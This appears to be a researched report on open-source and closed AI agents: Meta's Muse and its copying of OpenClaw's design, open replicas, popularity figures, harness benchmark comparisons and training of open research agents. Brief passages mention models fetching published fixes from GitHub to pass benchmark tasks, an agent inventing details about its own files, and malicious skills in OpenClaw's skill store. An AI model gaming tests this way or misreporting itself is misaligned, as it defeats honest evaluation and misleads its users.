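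Hermes, from the AI company Nous Research, is a similar open-source agent. It connects to Telegram, WhatsApp, Slack and other chat services, has persistent memory, runs scheduled tasks and can isolate its work in sandboxes. Xataka's writer now prefers it to OpenClaw. Users can therefore switch from one open project to another and still keep an agent on their own machine.

### Muse and the SOUL.md file

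Meta launched Muse, its own personal agent, in the United States on 8 September 2026. It runs on Muse Spark, a closed model made by the company's Superintelligence Labs. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026), Muse can send email, book travel, fill in forms and negotiate for its user, and it keeps working after the user closes the app. People talk to it in its own app or in WhatsApp.

Months earlier, the news site The Information had reported that Meta was working on a consumer version of OpenClaw under the working name Hatch. One reason it gave was that OpenClaw was too complicated for most people without technical knowledge, according to Gizmodo's *Meta Reportedly Building OpenClaw-Like Agent Called 'Hatch'*. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had also said he wanted agents more accessible than OpenClaw, according to Engadget's *Meta reveals its AI agent that can shop, send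 emails*.

After the launch, users began comparing Muse's internal files with OpenClaw's. Ansh Nanda, who co-founded an AI app company, posted a conversation in which Muse called the resemblance an exact match. Other users then shared their own findings.

Both agents had a SOUL.md file, a plain-text document that sets an agent's tone, values and limits. TechCrunch reported that several file names matched and the contents were practically identical, according to Infobae's *Meta admitió que su asistente Muse copió el diseño del proyecto* (2026).

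Nat Friedman, head of product at Meta Superintelligence Labs, responded on X on 21 September that Meta had built Muse from scratch but that it was "definitely heavily inspired as a product by openclaw". After trying OpenClaw in January, he had bought hundreds of Mac minis for his team to use it. When someone asked about the file names and the near-identical SOUL.md, he replied that Steinberger had got those things exactly right.

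Muse's statements about its files would be weak evidence on their own, because an agent can make up such details, as Manus did. Friedman's reply is much stronger evidence, because he knew how Meta had built the product and had little reason to admit a resemblance that didn't exist.

His claim that Meta built Muse from scratch could be true even though the files match. A harness can put a text such as SOUL.md in any model's prompt, so engineers can reproduce part of an agent's character without using any of its code. The matching files do not show that Meta copied OpenClaw's code, and outsiders cannot check because Muse's code is private. Infobae's headline says Meta admitted to copying the design, which fits the evidence better than a claim about code would.

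Despite the resemblance, Meta might have built a personal agent without OpenClaw. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) describes Muse as long in development and part of a wider plan of Zuckerberg's. Friedman's account supports the narrower conclusion that OpenClaw shaped what the team built.

Meta's main additions were in the hosted service. Each Muse runs on its own virtual machine, a simulated computer in Meta's cloud that also holds the user's data. A second agent, the Sentinel, controls the connection to the internet and can allow an action, block it or ask the user. Credentials go into secure storage, so Muse can use a password without reading it. Axios also reports that users can limit a permission to one task, one service or a period of time. Most of these details come from Meta's own descriptions of its safeguards.

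The launch version could pay through Link, a Stripe service that creates a single-use card for each purchase. It could also connect to Ticketmaster, OpenTable and Google Workspace. Ordinary customers could use all this without installing a harness, getting an API key or choosing a model. Meta offered a free tier and subscriptions at $20 and $100 a month.

### OpenMuse, a free copy of Muse

By late September 2026, the software company CopilotKit had published OpenMuse, an open-source agent modelled on Muse. Like OpenHands, it uses the permissive MIT licence, which allows commercial use. *Meta Muse'a açık kaynaklı alternatif geldi*, an article on the Turkish technology site DonanımHaber, describes an early alpha version aimed mainly at developers.

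OpenMuse could plan a task, visit websites in a Chromium-based browser and report its findings in the chat. With an optional Docker workspace, it could also run commands, edit files and work with PDFs. In Gmail, it could search conversations, read messages and attachments, and prepare drafts. It could also display Google Calendar events and prepare additions, changes and deletions.

The alpha lacked Muse's independent shopping and booking, its voice features and its wider range of social and financial connections, all of which CopilotKit put on its roadmap. Voice is mainly an engineering task, because developers can connect existing speech models. Shopping is harder to reproduce because Meta's version depends partly on arrangements with payment companies and shops. For example, it included Link's purchase protection for lost or damaged goods.

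The copy also took much more work to set up. Users had to install two developer tools, download the code, choose a model from a provider such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, and supply an API key. The iPhone and Android versions were development builds that needed a working OpenMuse server.

| | OpenClaw | Muse | OpenMuse alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source code | open | closed | open |
| Where the agent runs | user's own device | virtual machine in Meta's cloud | user's own computer or server |
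| Model | user's choice | Muse Spark | user's choice |
| How a person starts | installs it, at first through the command line | opens an app or WhatsApp | installs developer tools and adds an API key |

OpenMuse restored control over where data is kept and a choice of models, both of which OpenClaw already offered. It therefore added less to what the public could do than a copy of a wholly new product would have. Its main contribution was a second open-source base to build on, structured more like Meta's product.

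In October, CopilotKit's website still listed OpenMuse among its products, but the listing does not show whether the missing functions had been added. The site also listed a newer copy, OpenDots, which CopilotKit describes as an open-source template for always-on AI coworkers that can move between text, calls and the workplace chat service Slack. The name and description suggest that it copies OpenAI's Dots.

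A banner on the same site promoted an event about OpenBot, another CopilotKit agent. CodeKK's *OpenBot*, a copy of the project's introduction, has a badge describing the agent as a free alternative to a product called Grok Bot. By November, CopilotKit's *OpenBot* had desktop downloads for Mac and Windows and permission controls for companies. CopilotKit evidently copies popular agents regularly to attract developers to its software.

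Other developers also copied Muse. nano-muse's *nanoMuse* describes an agent with a name and a face that keeps working while its app is closed, remembers the user, and asks before doing anything irreversible. Nearly all of these promised features match ones in Meta's own publicity, but listing them is not evidence that they work well.

Meanwhile, Meta kept changing the original. *Introducing Muse in the UK* (2026), published in November, describes the addition of payment through Shop Pay and "spaces", which are custom trackers and planners that Muse builds and keeps up to date. It also describes a choice of hundreds of voices.

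### What stars and downloads measure

Most published figures on the popularity of open-source agents are counts of stars on GitHub, the website where many open-source projects keep their code. Anyone with an account can star a project with one click, usually to save it for later or to show approval. Star counts don't directly measure use, because people may star a program they never install, and daily users may never star it.

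Wang and colleagues reported 32,000 stars for OpenHands in its early period. OpenClaw had 196,000 by 15 February 2026. In August, the open-source software directory OpenAlternative listed 392,872 stars for an assistant whose description matches OpenClaw's. If it is the same project, OpenClaw gained its first 196,000 stars in under three months and about as many again over roughly the next six, so it was gaining stars more slowly. The directory also listed 256,504 stars for Nous Research's agent. CopilotKit's OpenBot had 13,100 in November.

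Contributor and commit counts are better evidence than stars that people are working on a project, though they are also weak evidence of use. OpenClaw had 600 contributors in February, about three times as many as OpenHands had when Wang and colleagues wrote their paper. OpenClaw still had more than 300 stars for every contributor.

Counts of running copies would be more informative, but a program on someone's own computer does not necessarily report to anyone. A partial count exists because some owners left their installations reachable from the open internet. According to Xataka, there were 42,000 of these at one point. The total must have been higher, since a well-configured installation would not be counted. The count also doesn't show how many were in daily use or how many belonged to the same person.

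Muse recorded more than 902,000 downloads in its first six days, according to Asianet Newsable. Infobae, citing CNN, put the total above 2.5 million by 23 September. Downloads do not measure regular use, and there is no way to convert stars into downloads. Still, the figures are consistent with OpenClaw's design reaching far more people once a large company offered it as a ready-made app.

### Reusable parts, shared conventions and new models

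Frameworks spread capabilities partly by saving developers work. The OpenHands developers adapted file-editing tools from two earlier open-source agents, SWE-agent and Aider, and took their browser commands from BrowserGym, a research project. LG and Nvidia could start from a working personal agent and focus on their own additions. Such reuse may allow small teams to take on projects they otherwise couldn't.

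Large companies depend less on reusable code. Meta had the engineers to write Muse from scratch, but it took from OpenClaw a working design and evidence that people wanted such an agent. Because OpenClaw's code was public, the design was easy to study in detail, including the exact wording of files such as SOUL.md. Knowledge also spreads when companies hire people, as OpenAI did with Steinberger.

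Shared conventions make it easier to combine work from different projects. For example, a developer who writes a skill in OpenClaw's format can offer it to every OpenClaw user without changing the agent. When the security firm Koi Security audited the project's skill store, it contained 2,857 skills, some of them malicious. Another convention, MCP, lets one connector to an outside service work with many harnesses.

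In October 2026, CopilotKit released version 1.0 of AG-UI (Agent–User Interaction), an open protocol for connecting an agent to the application that people see. CopilotKit's *Introducing AG-UI 1.0* explains that the protocol covers tool results, token usage and interruptions for human approval. An application that follows it can work with a different agent without a new interface, and OpenBot accepts any agent that uses it. CopilotKit sells products around AG-UI, so its announcement is not independent evidence of wide adoption.

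A convention can also spread without a formal standard. OpenClaw users instructed their agent by chat message, and Meta designed Muse to be used the same way, including through WhatsApp. People need little new knowledge to talk to an agent in a messaging app, though they may need more to install it.

Finally, a framework can turn a new model into a better agent almost immediately. OpenClaw users, for example, can switch to a new model as soon as the framework supports it. OpenHands published results with the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet on November 1. If thousands of people use the same framework, they can all benefit from a new model without waiting for a company to build a product around it.

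Users of an open-source agent can quickly lose access to the model it runs on. OpenClaw users could at first run the agent on their existing Claude subscriptions, but Anthropic later prohibited this.

A better model can greatly improve an agent's performance. When Wang and colleagues ran one version of their general agent on SWE-bench Lite, it solved 7.0% of the tasks with GPT-4o mini, 22.0% with GPT-4o and 26.0% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The harness was the same each time, so most of the difference came from the models, which the framework's developers had not made.

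## How much of a closed agent's performance lies in the part that can be copied?

Someone copying a closed agent can write a new harness and pay to use the same model through its API. The copy then performs worse only to the extent that the closed harness is better than the free ones. Researchers measure this difference by running one model on the same tasks in several harnesses. In the most careful experiment with coding agents, a strong model did about as well in two open-source harnesses as in Claude Code, Anthropic's closed one. People with free software and a paid API account could therefore get nearly all of Claude Code's measured performance.

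A bad harness can still make a good model score poorly, and some studies report gaps of more than 20 points between harnesses. Many of the largest gaps come from small models or from harnesses that researchers had connected poorly to the benchmark.

### Seven models in three coding harnesses

Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, ran seven models in Claude Code and in two open-source harnesses, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode. mini-SWE-agent is deliberately minimal. Its only tool is a command line, and it never shortens the history, so a long attempt ends when the history outgrows the context window. Like Claude Code, OpenCode has separate tools for reading and editing files, sends the model long instructions, and shortens the history automatically.

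The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, except for eight that need a public web service. All seven models attempted the 45 hardest tasks, which annotators had rated as more than an hour's work, and four models also attempted the other 447. The agents worked offline. In earlier runs with web access, the DeepSeek and Qwen models had fetched the published fix from GitHub in 312 of 439 attempts, so Liu and Han discarded those results.

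Claude Code has its best chance to stand out with Claude Opus 5.5, because Anthropic makes both and Claude Code reaches other companies' models through a compatibility layer that might hold it back. On the 391 easier tasks that all three harnesses completed with this model, Claude Code passed 372 (95.1%), OpenCode 365 (93.4%) and mini-SWE-agent 364 (93.1%). The three harnesses had the same outcome on 373 tasks and differed on 18. Claude Code passed 11 tasks that mini-SWE-agent failed, and mini-SWE-agent passed 3 that Claude Code failed. After Liu and Han adjusted for testing several pairs, neither of Claude Code's leads was statistically significant, and the estimated range for each lead was about 0 to 4 percentage points.

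Scores this high leave little room for a better harness to improve them. Leaked answers to SWE-bench Verified could also hide a difference between harnesses, since a model that has memorized a fix needs less help from its harness. The 45 hardest tasks leave more room for improvement, and Claude Code did not lead on them with Opus 5.5. The table shows how many of these tasks each combination passed in each run.

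| Model | Claude Code | mini-SWE-agent | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36, 37, 36 | 37 | 38 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 24, 23 | 21, 20 | 27, 27 |
| HY4-Preview | 23, 24 | 26, 24 | 21, 24 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 22, 19 | 20, 18 | 18, 18 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 21, 23 | 22 | 19 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 19 of 43, 20 | 17, 18 | 17, 14 of 44 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 11, 10 | 15, 13 | 11, 11 |

Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode each scored highest with two of the seven models, and Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent tied for first with DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Claude Code's average score across the seven models was 0.4 points higher than mini-SWE-agent's and 1.5 points higher than OpenCode's. Both differences are well within the range expected from chance.

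Failing to find a difference is weak evidence that none exists, so Liu and Han also calculated how large a difference their data could rule out. On the 447 easier tasks, they compared three pairs of harnesses with each of four models. In eight of these twelve comparisons, the data ruled out a gap of more than 5 points in either direction. Averaged over the four models, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by 0.2 points, and the data ruled out a difference of more than 2. Claude Code sends the most text with each request and mini-SWE-agent the least, so most of the additional text had little effect on the average pass rate.

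### Why a gap means little without a rerun

An agent's score varies by chance between runs of the same test. Most published comparisons of harnesses do not include repeat runs, so readers cannot tell whether a gap in scores comes from the harness.

A single run can be misleading. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash passed 368 of the 445 easier tasks in mini-SWE-agent and 369 in OpenCode, a gap of 0.2 points. When Liu and Han repeated both runs unchanged, it passed 360 and 375, a gap of 3.4 points. The second gap was statistically significant on its own, so a researcher with only that run could reasonably have reported that OpenCode was better. Over both runs combined, the gap was 1.8 points and not significant.

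Liu and Han also counted how many tasks changed from pass to fail or from fail to pass. Among the hardest tasks, a rerun changed a median of 13% of outcomes. Switching harnesses also changed 13%, and switching models changed 26%. Total scores move less because gains and losses mostly cancel out.

A harness that is reliably better at certain tasks should outperform on the same tasks in a rerun. Liu and Han tested this with the two Qwen models. In 12 comparisons, exactly one of two harnesses succeeded at a task in each run. The same harness succeeded both times in 5 of them and the other 7 switched, about what chance would produce.

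Small gaps are therefore very hard to establish. A single comparison on 45 tasks would detect a true difference of 13 points only about half the time, and one on 445 tasks would detect a difference of about 5 points four times in five. Some advertised gains are smaller still. Zhipu AI, which makes the GLM models, claims that its own harness scores 2.4 points above Claude Code with the same model. The claim may be true, but one run of each harness on a few hundred tasks could not show it.

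### Exceptions in both directions

The choice of harness noticeably affected some results in the experiment. With Qwen3.8-27B on the easier tasks, OpenCode scored 70.1%, against 78.2% for Claude Code and 79.3% for mini-SWE-agent. The likely cause is a limit on the length of a single model response. When a response hits this limit, Claude Code prompts the model to continue, but OpenCode does not. In OpenCode, 34 attempts ended at the limit, and 33 of them failed.

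Liu and Han then raised OpenCode's limit and reran the 73 affected tasks twice. Passes rose from 86 to 99 out of 146, which supports the explanation but could still be due to chance. If the explanation is right, a developer could close part of the gap by changing one setting.

With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the hardest tasks, OpenCode passed 27 of 45 in both runs, while mini-SWE-agent passed 21 and 20, a difference of about 14 percentage points. On the easier tasks with the same model, the two harnesses were less than 2 points apart. A developer choosing a harness would therefore have to test it with the model and the kind of work they have in mind.

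With Claude Opus 5, a year-old release of Claude Code passed 34 of the 45 hardest tasks, and the current release passed 35 or 36. Removing the file-editing tools did not lower the score (36 or 37 passes), because the model edited files through the command line instead. A test this small could miss a difference of several points, but the results don't suggest that an open copy a year behind Claude Code would be much worse at repairing software.

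### What the harness changes about cost

Harnesses differed more consistently in token use. With GLM-5.3-Flash on the hardest tasks, an attempt cost 3 to 4 times as much in Claude Code as in OpenCode. Over two runs, Claude Code passed 41 of 90 attempts and OpenCode passed 36, a difference that could be due to chance. Each solved task cost 4.28 yuan in Claude Code and 1.36 yuan in OpenCode.

Part of the difference comes from text that the harness resends with every request. Claude Code's instructions and tool descriptions take up about 16,600 tokens, OpenCode's 7,000 and mini-SWE-agent's 800. Claude Code also appears to keep more of the model's earlier reasoning in the history.

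However, a short prompt does not always make an agent cheaper to run. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, mini-SWE-agent needed 141 steps per attempt, compared with 104 for Claude Code. The history grew with each step, so mini-SWE-agent used the most tokens despite being the lightest harness. With Claude Opus 5.5, the three harnesses cost almost the same, at $0.42 per attempt for Claude Code and $0.39 for each of the others.

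In *Claw-SWE-Bench*, Zheng, Han and colleagues (2026) found that cost also varied widely among open-source harnesses. They tested seven on 350 software repairs in eight groups of programming languages, with three runs of each combination. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, Hermes solved 81.7% of the tasks for $36 in total, ZeroClaw solved 76.1% for $99, and GenericAgent solved 71.5% for $12. The choice among open-source harnesses may affect a user's API bill more than the choice between an open and a closed one.

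### Harness-Bench: office work as well as code

Repairing software is a narrow test of agents that people also use for reports, spreadsheets and records. *Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) has 300 tasks that cover several kinds of work. In one, the agent cleans sales data and writes a report about it. Each task has three to seven separately scored parts, so an agent that cleans the data correctly but gets the report wrong scores 0.79. An agent that discloses private data or tampers with protected files scores zero.

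Yao and colleagues ran seven harnesses with ten models on 274 of the tasks, and with seven models on the 26 that involve images or other non-text material. Claude Code was the only closed harness. The scores below are averages out of 100. "Full credit" is the percentage of attempts that completed every part, and the costs exclude the two models that ran locally.

| Harness | Score | Full credit | Cost per task |
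|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode | 66.3 | 27.0% | $0.242 |
| Hermes | 65.8 | 26.6% | $0.244 |
| OpenClaw | 65.5 | 27.1% | $0.153 |
| Claude Code | 65.5 | 24.6% | $0.174 |
| Codex | 65.3 | 23.8% | $0.222 |
| Goose | 62.0 | 26.1% | $0.277 |
| Nanobot | 59.7 | 24.1% | $0.435 |

The first five agents scored within one point of each other. OpenClaw, which anyone can download, matched Claude Code's score and completed slightly more tasks in full at a lower cost. None of the ten models was Claude, so Claude Code ran only on other companies' models.

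Codex, OpenAI's own harness, ran with three versions of GPT-5.6, and its results suggest that the maker's harness has no general advantage. On the 274 general tasks, it ranked sixth, sixth and fifth of the seven harnesses. It ranked first with two of the versions and second with the third on tasks with images, but there were only 26 of these, too few to establish much. DeepSeek's own harness fits the general result, ranking fourth of seven with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash in Zheng and colleagues' comparison, behind Hermes, OpenClaw and nanobot.

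Yao and colleagues ran each combination of task, model and harness only once. The averages in the table are still fairly stable, because each covers 2,922 attempts, but the gaps for individual models are less certain. For nine of the ten models, the best and worst harnesses were 5.0 to 9.5 points apart on the general tasks. Some gap would appear by chance even if all seven harnesses were equally good. Suppose chance alone gave each score a standard deviation of 1.5 points, about the smallest that researchers have found when rerunning agents on SWE-bench Verified. The best of seven equal harnesses would then beat the worst by about 2.7 standard deviations, or 4 points, on average.

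Chance doesn't explain all the differences, though. Nanobot came last with six of the ten models, which is hard to attribute to luck. With Qwen3.8-27B, Goose scored 25.9 and OpenCode 65.1, partly because Qwen repeatedly called a file-reading tool that Goose doesn't have. Other models used Goose's command line to read the same files.

Matching the harness to the model helped only slightly overall. Yao and colleagues chose the best harness for each model on some tasks, then tested those choices on other tasks. Compared with using one harness for every model, this changed the average score by no more than 0.14 points and raised the share of tasks completed in full by 2.5 to 2.7 points.

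### How much of the variation belongs to the harness

Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026) measured the harness's contribution in *MedicalHarness*. They ran five open-weight models in Claude Code, Codex, OpenClaw, Hermes and ZeroClaw on 107 medical tasks, such as calculating risk scores and finding a fact in a long patient history. They ran each combination three times so they could separate chance from the other causes.

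Their method treats each score as a sum:

score = overall average + model effect + harness effect + interaction + chance

The model effect is how far a model's average across all harnesses lies above or below the overall average, and the harness effect is the same measure for a harness. The interaction is how much better or worse a model and harness perform together than expected from these two effects, for example because the model uses that harness's tools poorly. The researchers then square each effect and calculate its share of the total variation.

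Averaged over four types of task, the model accounted for 58% of the variation in scores, the harness for 12%, the interaction between the two for 12% and chance for 18%. Changing the model should therefore usually affect the score more than changing the harness. Because these shares are based on squared differences, the typical effect of the model was about twice that of the harness, rather than five times.

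These percentages describe differences among the particular models and harnesses in the study, so 58% is not the share of the work that the model does. Adding a much stronger model would have raised the model's share, and adding a broken harness would have raised the harness's share. The split also varied by task. When agents had to search long patient histories, the harness and the interaction together accounted for 40%.

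On the two types of task that Wang and colleagues could check, scores differed mainly because some harnesses delivered an answer more often than others. With one Qwen model, ZeroClaw ran out of time in 50 of 96 attempts at the calculation tasks. On questions that every harness answered, scores usually differed by only 0.02 to 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1.

In the study, the closed harness, Claude Code, had a clear advantage with only one of the five models, OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B. With that model, Claude Code scored 0.26 on web browser tasks, while the next best harness scored 0.03. It also led on patient histories, by 0.80 to 0.68. In the other 18 of the 20 comparisons, no harness was clearly ahead of the runner-up. Replacing Claude Code with an open harness would have greatly reduced performance with GPT-OSS-120B, but there was no clear evidence of a similar loss with the other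 four models.

### Where the large gaps come from

Many engineers believe that harnesses matter far more than these results suggest. Guo and colleagues argue in their survey that harness design increasingly limits what agents can do. Older results support this view. For example, GPT-4's scores on SWE-bench varied widely in 2024, and the score of Hugging Face's replica fell sharply when it switched from code to JSON.

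The two views are compatible if most of the benefit comes from having any competent harness. A bad harness can then greatly reduce performance, while several good ones perform about equally. The size of a reported gap depends heavily on the weakest harness in the comparison.

Zheng and colleagues showed that a poor connection to the benchmark can greatly lower an agent's score. A harness needs an adapter, a small program that gives it the task and collects the result. With a minimal adapter, the model had to write its code changes as a patch, a format that fails if a line number or a blank line is wrong. OpenClaw with GLM 5.1 solved 19.3% of the tasks this way, and 69.1% of its patches could not be applied. With a full adapter, the model edited the files directly and the benchmark software produced the patch, and the same model in the same harness solved 71.2%.

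If researchers gave one harness the full adapter and another the minimal one, they could report a gap of more than 50 points that had almost nothing to do with either harness. Zheng and colleagues avoided this by using full adapters for all seven harnesses in their main comparison.

The harnesses' largest remaining gap was 24.3 points, between Hermes and GenericAgent with Qwen 3.6-flash, the weakest of the three models. With each of the other two models, the same two harnesses were about 10 points apart. Nanobot trailed Hermes by 10.3 points with Qwen but only 2.1 with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. Hermes had the highest average with each of the three models, which is some evidence that one harness can be better in general, but it led OpenClaw by only about 2 points each time.

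#### The 28-point gap on GAIA

*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested three harnesses with five models on GAIA's first two levels. With Claude Opus 4.7 on level 2, the best harness scored 84% and the worst 56%. Opus was the strongest of the three Claude models, so the result suggests that even strong models can depend on their harness.

The 28 points are hard to interpret because Starace changed the tools and the structure of the loop at the same time. The worst harness was a basic loop with its own web browser tool, while the other two had a search tool and a text editor. He also turned off the models' extended reasoning, which could make a harness that forces the model to plan look more useful than it would be in normal use.

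The 28-point gap also leaves out attempts that failed because of an error in the connection to Anthropic's servers. Counting those as wrong answers reduces the gap to 14 points. The 14-point figure lowers the better harnesses' scores for errors they didn't cause, but the 28-point figure could be too large if the failed attempts were on harder questions. With GPT-5.5, which didn't have the error, the gap was 6 points. All three were research harnesses, so the study does not show what a closed product would add.

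#### Small models on home computers

A model small enough to run on a home computer often lacks abilities that a larger model has built in, such as detecting that it has repeated the same failed action, so the harness has to supply them.

*Mingbird* (Wang and Huang, 2026) describes an open-source harness for such models. When the model signals that it has finished, the harness checks whether the required files exist and rejects the signal if they don't. With a version of Google's Gemma that has about two billion parameters, Mingbird scored 0.821 out of 1 on 18 tasks, while the best of three other open harnesses scored 0.271. With the same model, 53 of the other harnesses' 54 attempts stopped within two minutes, although each had at least 90 minutes available.

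A second study, *Harness Leverage Across Model Size* (Wang and Huang, 2026), tested five harnesses with models of 0.75 to 4.7 billion parameters. Of 357 attempts, 127 produced none of the required files, and 85 of those ended without any error message. This happened in 69% of attempts with mini-SWE-agent and 6% with Mingbird. One simple rule, which stops the model from repeating an action, added 0.411 points out of 1 to the smallest model's score.

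Wang and Huang developed both the winning harness and the tasks, so independent tests might find a smaller advantage. Still, the failures they describe could plausibly explain why the same mini-SWE-agent does so badly with tiny models and so well with Claude Opus 5.5. The evidence doesn't show that harnesses matter steadily less as models improve, and Wang and Huang concluded that they could not settle the question with their own data.

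#### Tasks that last for hours

In *Autolab* (2026), Xu, Huang and colleagues gave agents 2 to 12 hours to improve working software, for example by making a program run faster. They tested four models in three open-source harnesses on 25 of these tasks, with three runs each. The model Kimi K2.6 averaged 0.21 out of 1 in pi-mono and 0.64 in a modified mini-SWE-agent.

The modification was a new set of instructions telling the model to keep optimising rather than submit its first working version. Kimi evidently worked for longer with them, as each attempt cost $2.05 instead of $0.40. GPT-5.4 had the best score of the four models in pi-mono, at 0.50, but did slightly worse in the modified harness than in the benchmark's default one, so persistence did not help every model.

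This is probably the strongest evidence that a harness can matter a lot with capable models. But it gives little reason to think closed products have a lasting advantage, because plain-language instructions are among the easiest parts of a harness to copy. On long tasks, a replica's developers may gain more from testing such instructions than from adding tools.

### What these benchmarks leave out

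All these experiments use tasks with a clear end and a checkable result, and none ran an agent for weeks. People who use a personal agent every day also need it to work reliably for that long, remember what they told it and recover when a service changes.

Rare errors matter more in continuous use than in a benchmark. Suppose an agent makes a serious mistake, such as deleting the wrong email, once in every 1,000 tasks. A test of 391 tasks would have about a 68% chance (0.999³⁹¹) of containing no such mistake. Someone who gave the agent 20 tasks a day would see about seven such mistakes a year. Two harnesses with equal benchmark scores could therefore differ greatly in how safe they are to leave unattended.

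The tests also use no real accounts. Liu and Han kept their agents offline, and Yao and colleagues reproduced outside services on the test machine. An agent connected to someone's email and bank has to deal with expired logins, websites that block automated visitors and companies that refuse access. A closed product's maker can negotiate with those companies and employ people to repair broken connections. These advantages do not show up in an experiment that swaps harnesses.

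Claude Code is the only closed harness in these comparisons, and researchers can test it because it runs on their own machines and accepts other companies' models. Outsiders cannot put a different model into Deep Research or Muse, or run those products' harnesses separately, so they cannot measure how much the private engineering contributes. Some developers also train a model to work in a particular harness, and moving such a model to another harness could reduce its performance more than these results suggest.

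## Can open-weight models replace the closed model inside an agent?

A replica with a good harness can nearly match a closed coding agent if it uses the same model. Users can switch to an open-weight model to avoid depending on the closed model's provider, but performance may drop. On research benchmarks, the best open-weight agents now do about as well as OpenAI's Deep Research did in 2025. By most estimates from 2026, the newest closed models are roughly four to eight months ahead of open-weight models. Many agents described as open by their developers also use closed models for part of the work.

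### What a list of functions leaves out

A developer who knows what Deep Research does can write the search tool and the agent loop, but the model's skill at long searches comes from training. To reproduce that training, outsiders need tasks, an environment for the model to practise in and, ideally, records of what real users ask for.

A practice environment is an isolated computer on which a model can attempt a task and a program can check the result. For a single software repair, it must contain the project and everything needed to run it, and training may require thousands of environments at once. In *Orchard*, Peng, Yao and colleagues (2026) describe this as the basic bottleneck for open agent research. They estimate that 128 environments cost $7,078 for ten days with the hosting companies E2B and Daytona, but $3,362 with their own free software on rented servers, or $673 if those are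 spare servers that the cloud company can take back at short notice. These figures exclude the cost of running the model, but they suggest that a university team could afford the environments.

A company with millions of customers can also see which tasks they set, where the agent gets stuck and which answers they reject. Outsiders have only substitutes for this usage data. Xie, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *QUEST*, took topics from Google Trends so that their practice tasks would resemble what people look up. Peng and colleagues built tasks for a personal assistant partly from workflows on ClawHub, where OpenClaw users share skills. Neither source records how often an agent failed its users.

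### How a model learns to act as an agent

Developers usually start with a general open-weight model, such as one of Alibaba's Qwen models, and prepare a large set of practice tasks with checkable answers. Writing thousands of tasks by hand would be slow, so they have an agent write them. In *Cognitive Kernel-Pro*, from the Chinese company Tencent, an agent browses from a starting page, collects facts from several sites and writes a question that requires combining them. The agent already has the answer because it used that answer to build the question.

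Next, a capable model, called the teacher, attempts each task in a harness. *SERA* (2026), a paper on training coding agents, calls one complete attempt a rollout and its sequence of actions, observations and reasoning a trajectory. The developers discard the trajectories of failed rollouts and keep the rest as training examples. Tencent's team used GPT-4.1 as the teacher and let it try each question up to three times. They also gave it hints, which made success much more likely, and deleted the hints from the trajectories before training.

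In supervised fine-tuning, the student model learns to imitate the teacher by predicting each next token in these records. It learns the exact format for calling tools this way. According to *SERA*, a model that cannot reliably produce valid tool calls cannot work as a coding agent.

The student then practises through reinforcement learning, in which a program scores several attempts at each task. Both Tencent's team and QUEST's developers compare each attempt with the others at the same task:

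A = (R − μ) / σ

Here R is the attempt's score, μ is the group's average score and σ is its standard deviation. If one of four attempts scores 1 and the others score 0, the successful attempt gets +1.73 and each failure gets −0.58. If all four fail, they all get the same score and the model learns nothing from the task. Tencent's team therefore kept 400 tasks that the student had solved in only some of four attempts.

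Training on the live web can go wrong for reasons unrelated to the model. While Tencent was training a model with reinforcement learning, a firewall change disrupted access to Bing. The model's score on GAIA's 103 text-only questions fell from 43.7% to 36.2%, although the share of questions it solved at least once in three attempts rose from 47.6% to as much as 52.7%.

### Research agents from 2025 to 2026

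Tencent's results show that the choice of model mattered a great deal in 2025. In the same harness, Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered 57.6% of GAIA's 165 public questions correctly, while Tencent's own eight-billion-parameter model answered 32.7%, even with GPT-4.1 reading images for it and checking its work.

Alibaba's Tongyi DeepResearch, also from 2025, has about 30 billion parameters and came much closer to closed agents. In the comparison by Su and colleagues, it scored 32.9% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, while OpenAI's Deep Research scored 26.6%. On BrowseComp, which has 1,266 questions about facts that are hard to find online, Tongyi DeepResearch scored 43.4% and OpenAI's agent scored 51.5%.

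Su and colleagues also swapped models inside their own harness, MiroFlow. MiroThinker, a 72-billion-parameter open-weight model from their company, MiroMind, beat GPT-5 on GAIA's text-only questions (81.9% to 79.9%) and on the search benchmark xBench-DeepSearch (77.8% to 73.5%). It lost narrowly on two other benchmarks and by 16 points on BrowseComp (47.1% to 63.4%), one of the hardest tests of persistent searching. An open-weight model could replace GPT-5 on several kinds of research question, but not on those in BrowseComp.

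### QUEST's training method

Xie and colleagues at Ohio State University and Amazon released the QUEST models with their training data and code. The largest, QUEST-35B, started as a Qwen model with 35 billion parameters.

Earlier open agents were trained mainly on questions with one short answer, which prepared them poorly for writing reports with sources. QUEST's developers instead grade each answer with a rubric tree, a checklist whose general requirements branch into specific ones. If a task asks for three museums with free entry and a source for each, the tree has a branch for each museum, with separate checks that entry is free and that the cited page confirms it. An answer with two correct museums earns partial credit, so the model can still learn from it.

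To make a task, Claude Sonnet 4.5 browses the web on a trending topic, builds the tree and then writes a question to fit it. GPT-5 writes the program that does the marking. For open-ended reports, a model compares the agent's report with a reference report on the same subject. The training has three stages:

- about 1.36 million short exercises in condensing a research history or extracting the relevant part of a web page;
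- supervised fine-tuning on 23,920 recorded runs from 7,028 tasks, with Tongyi DeepResearch as the teacher;
- reinforcement learning on 1,133 tasks.

In the last stage, the score for each attempt is

R = 0.75*r* + 0.25*f* × *r*

where *r* is the rubric score and *f* is the share of citations that support the claims attached to them, leaving out any the checker could not judge. An answer that earns half the rubric credit, with 80% of its citations accurate, scores 0.375 + 0.1 = 0.475. Because *f* is multiplied by *r*, the model cannot earn points for accurate citations in a useless answer.

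### QUEST against closed agents

The table compares QUEST-35B with Deep Research and with the best closed system that Xie and colleagues list for each benchmark. The scores are out of 100.

| Benchmark | Main test | QUEST-35B | Deep Research | Best closed system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
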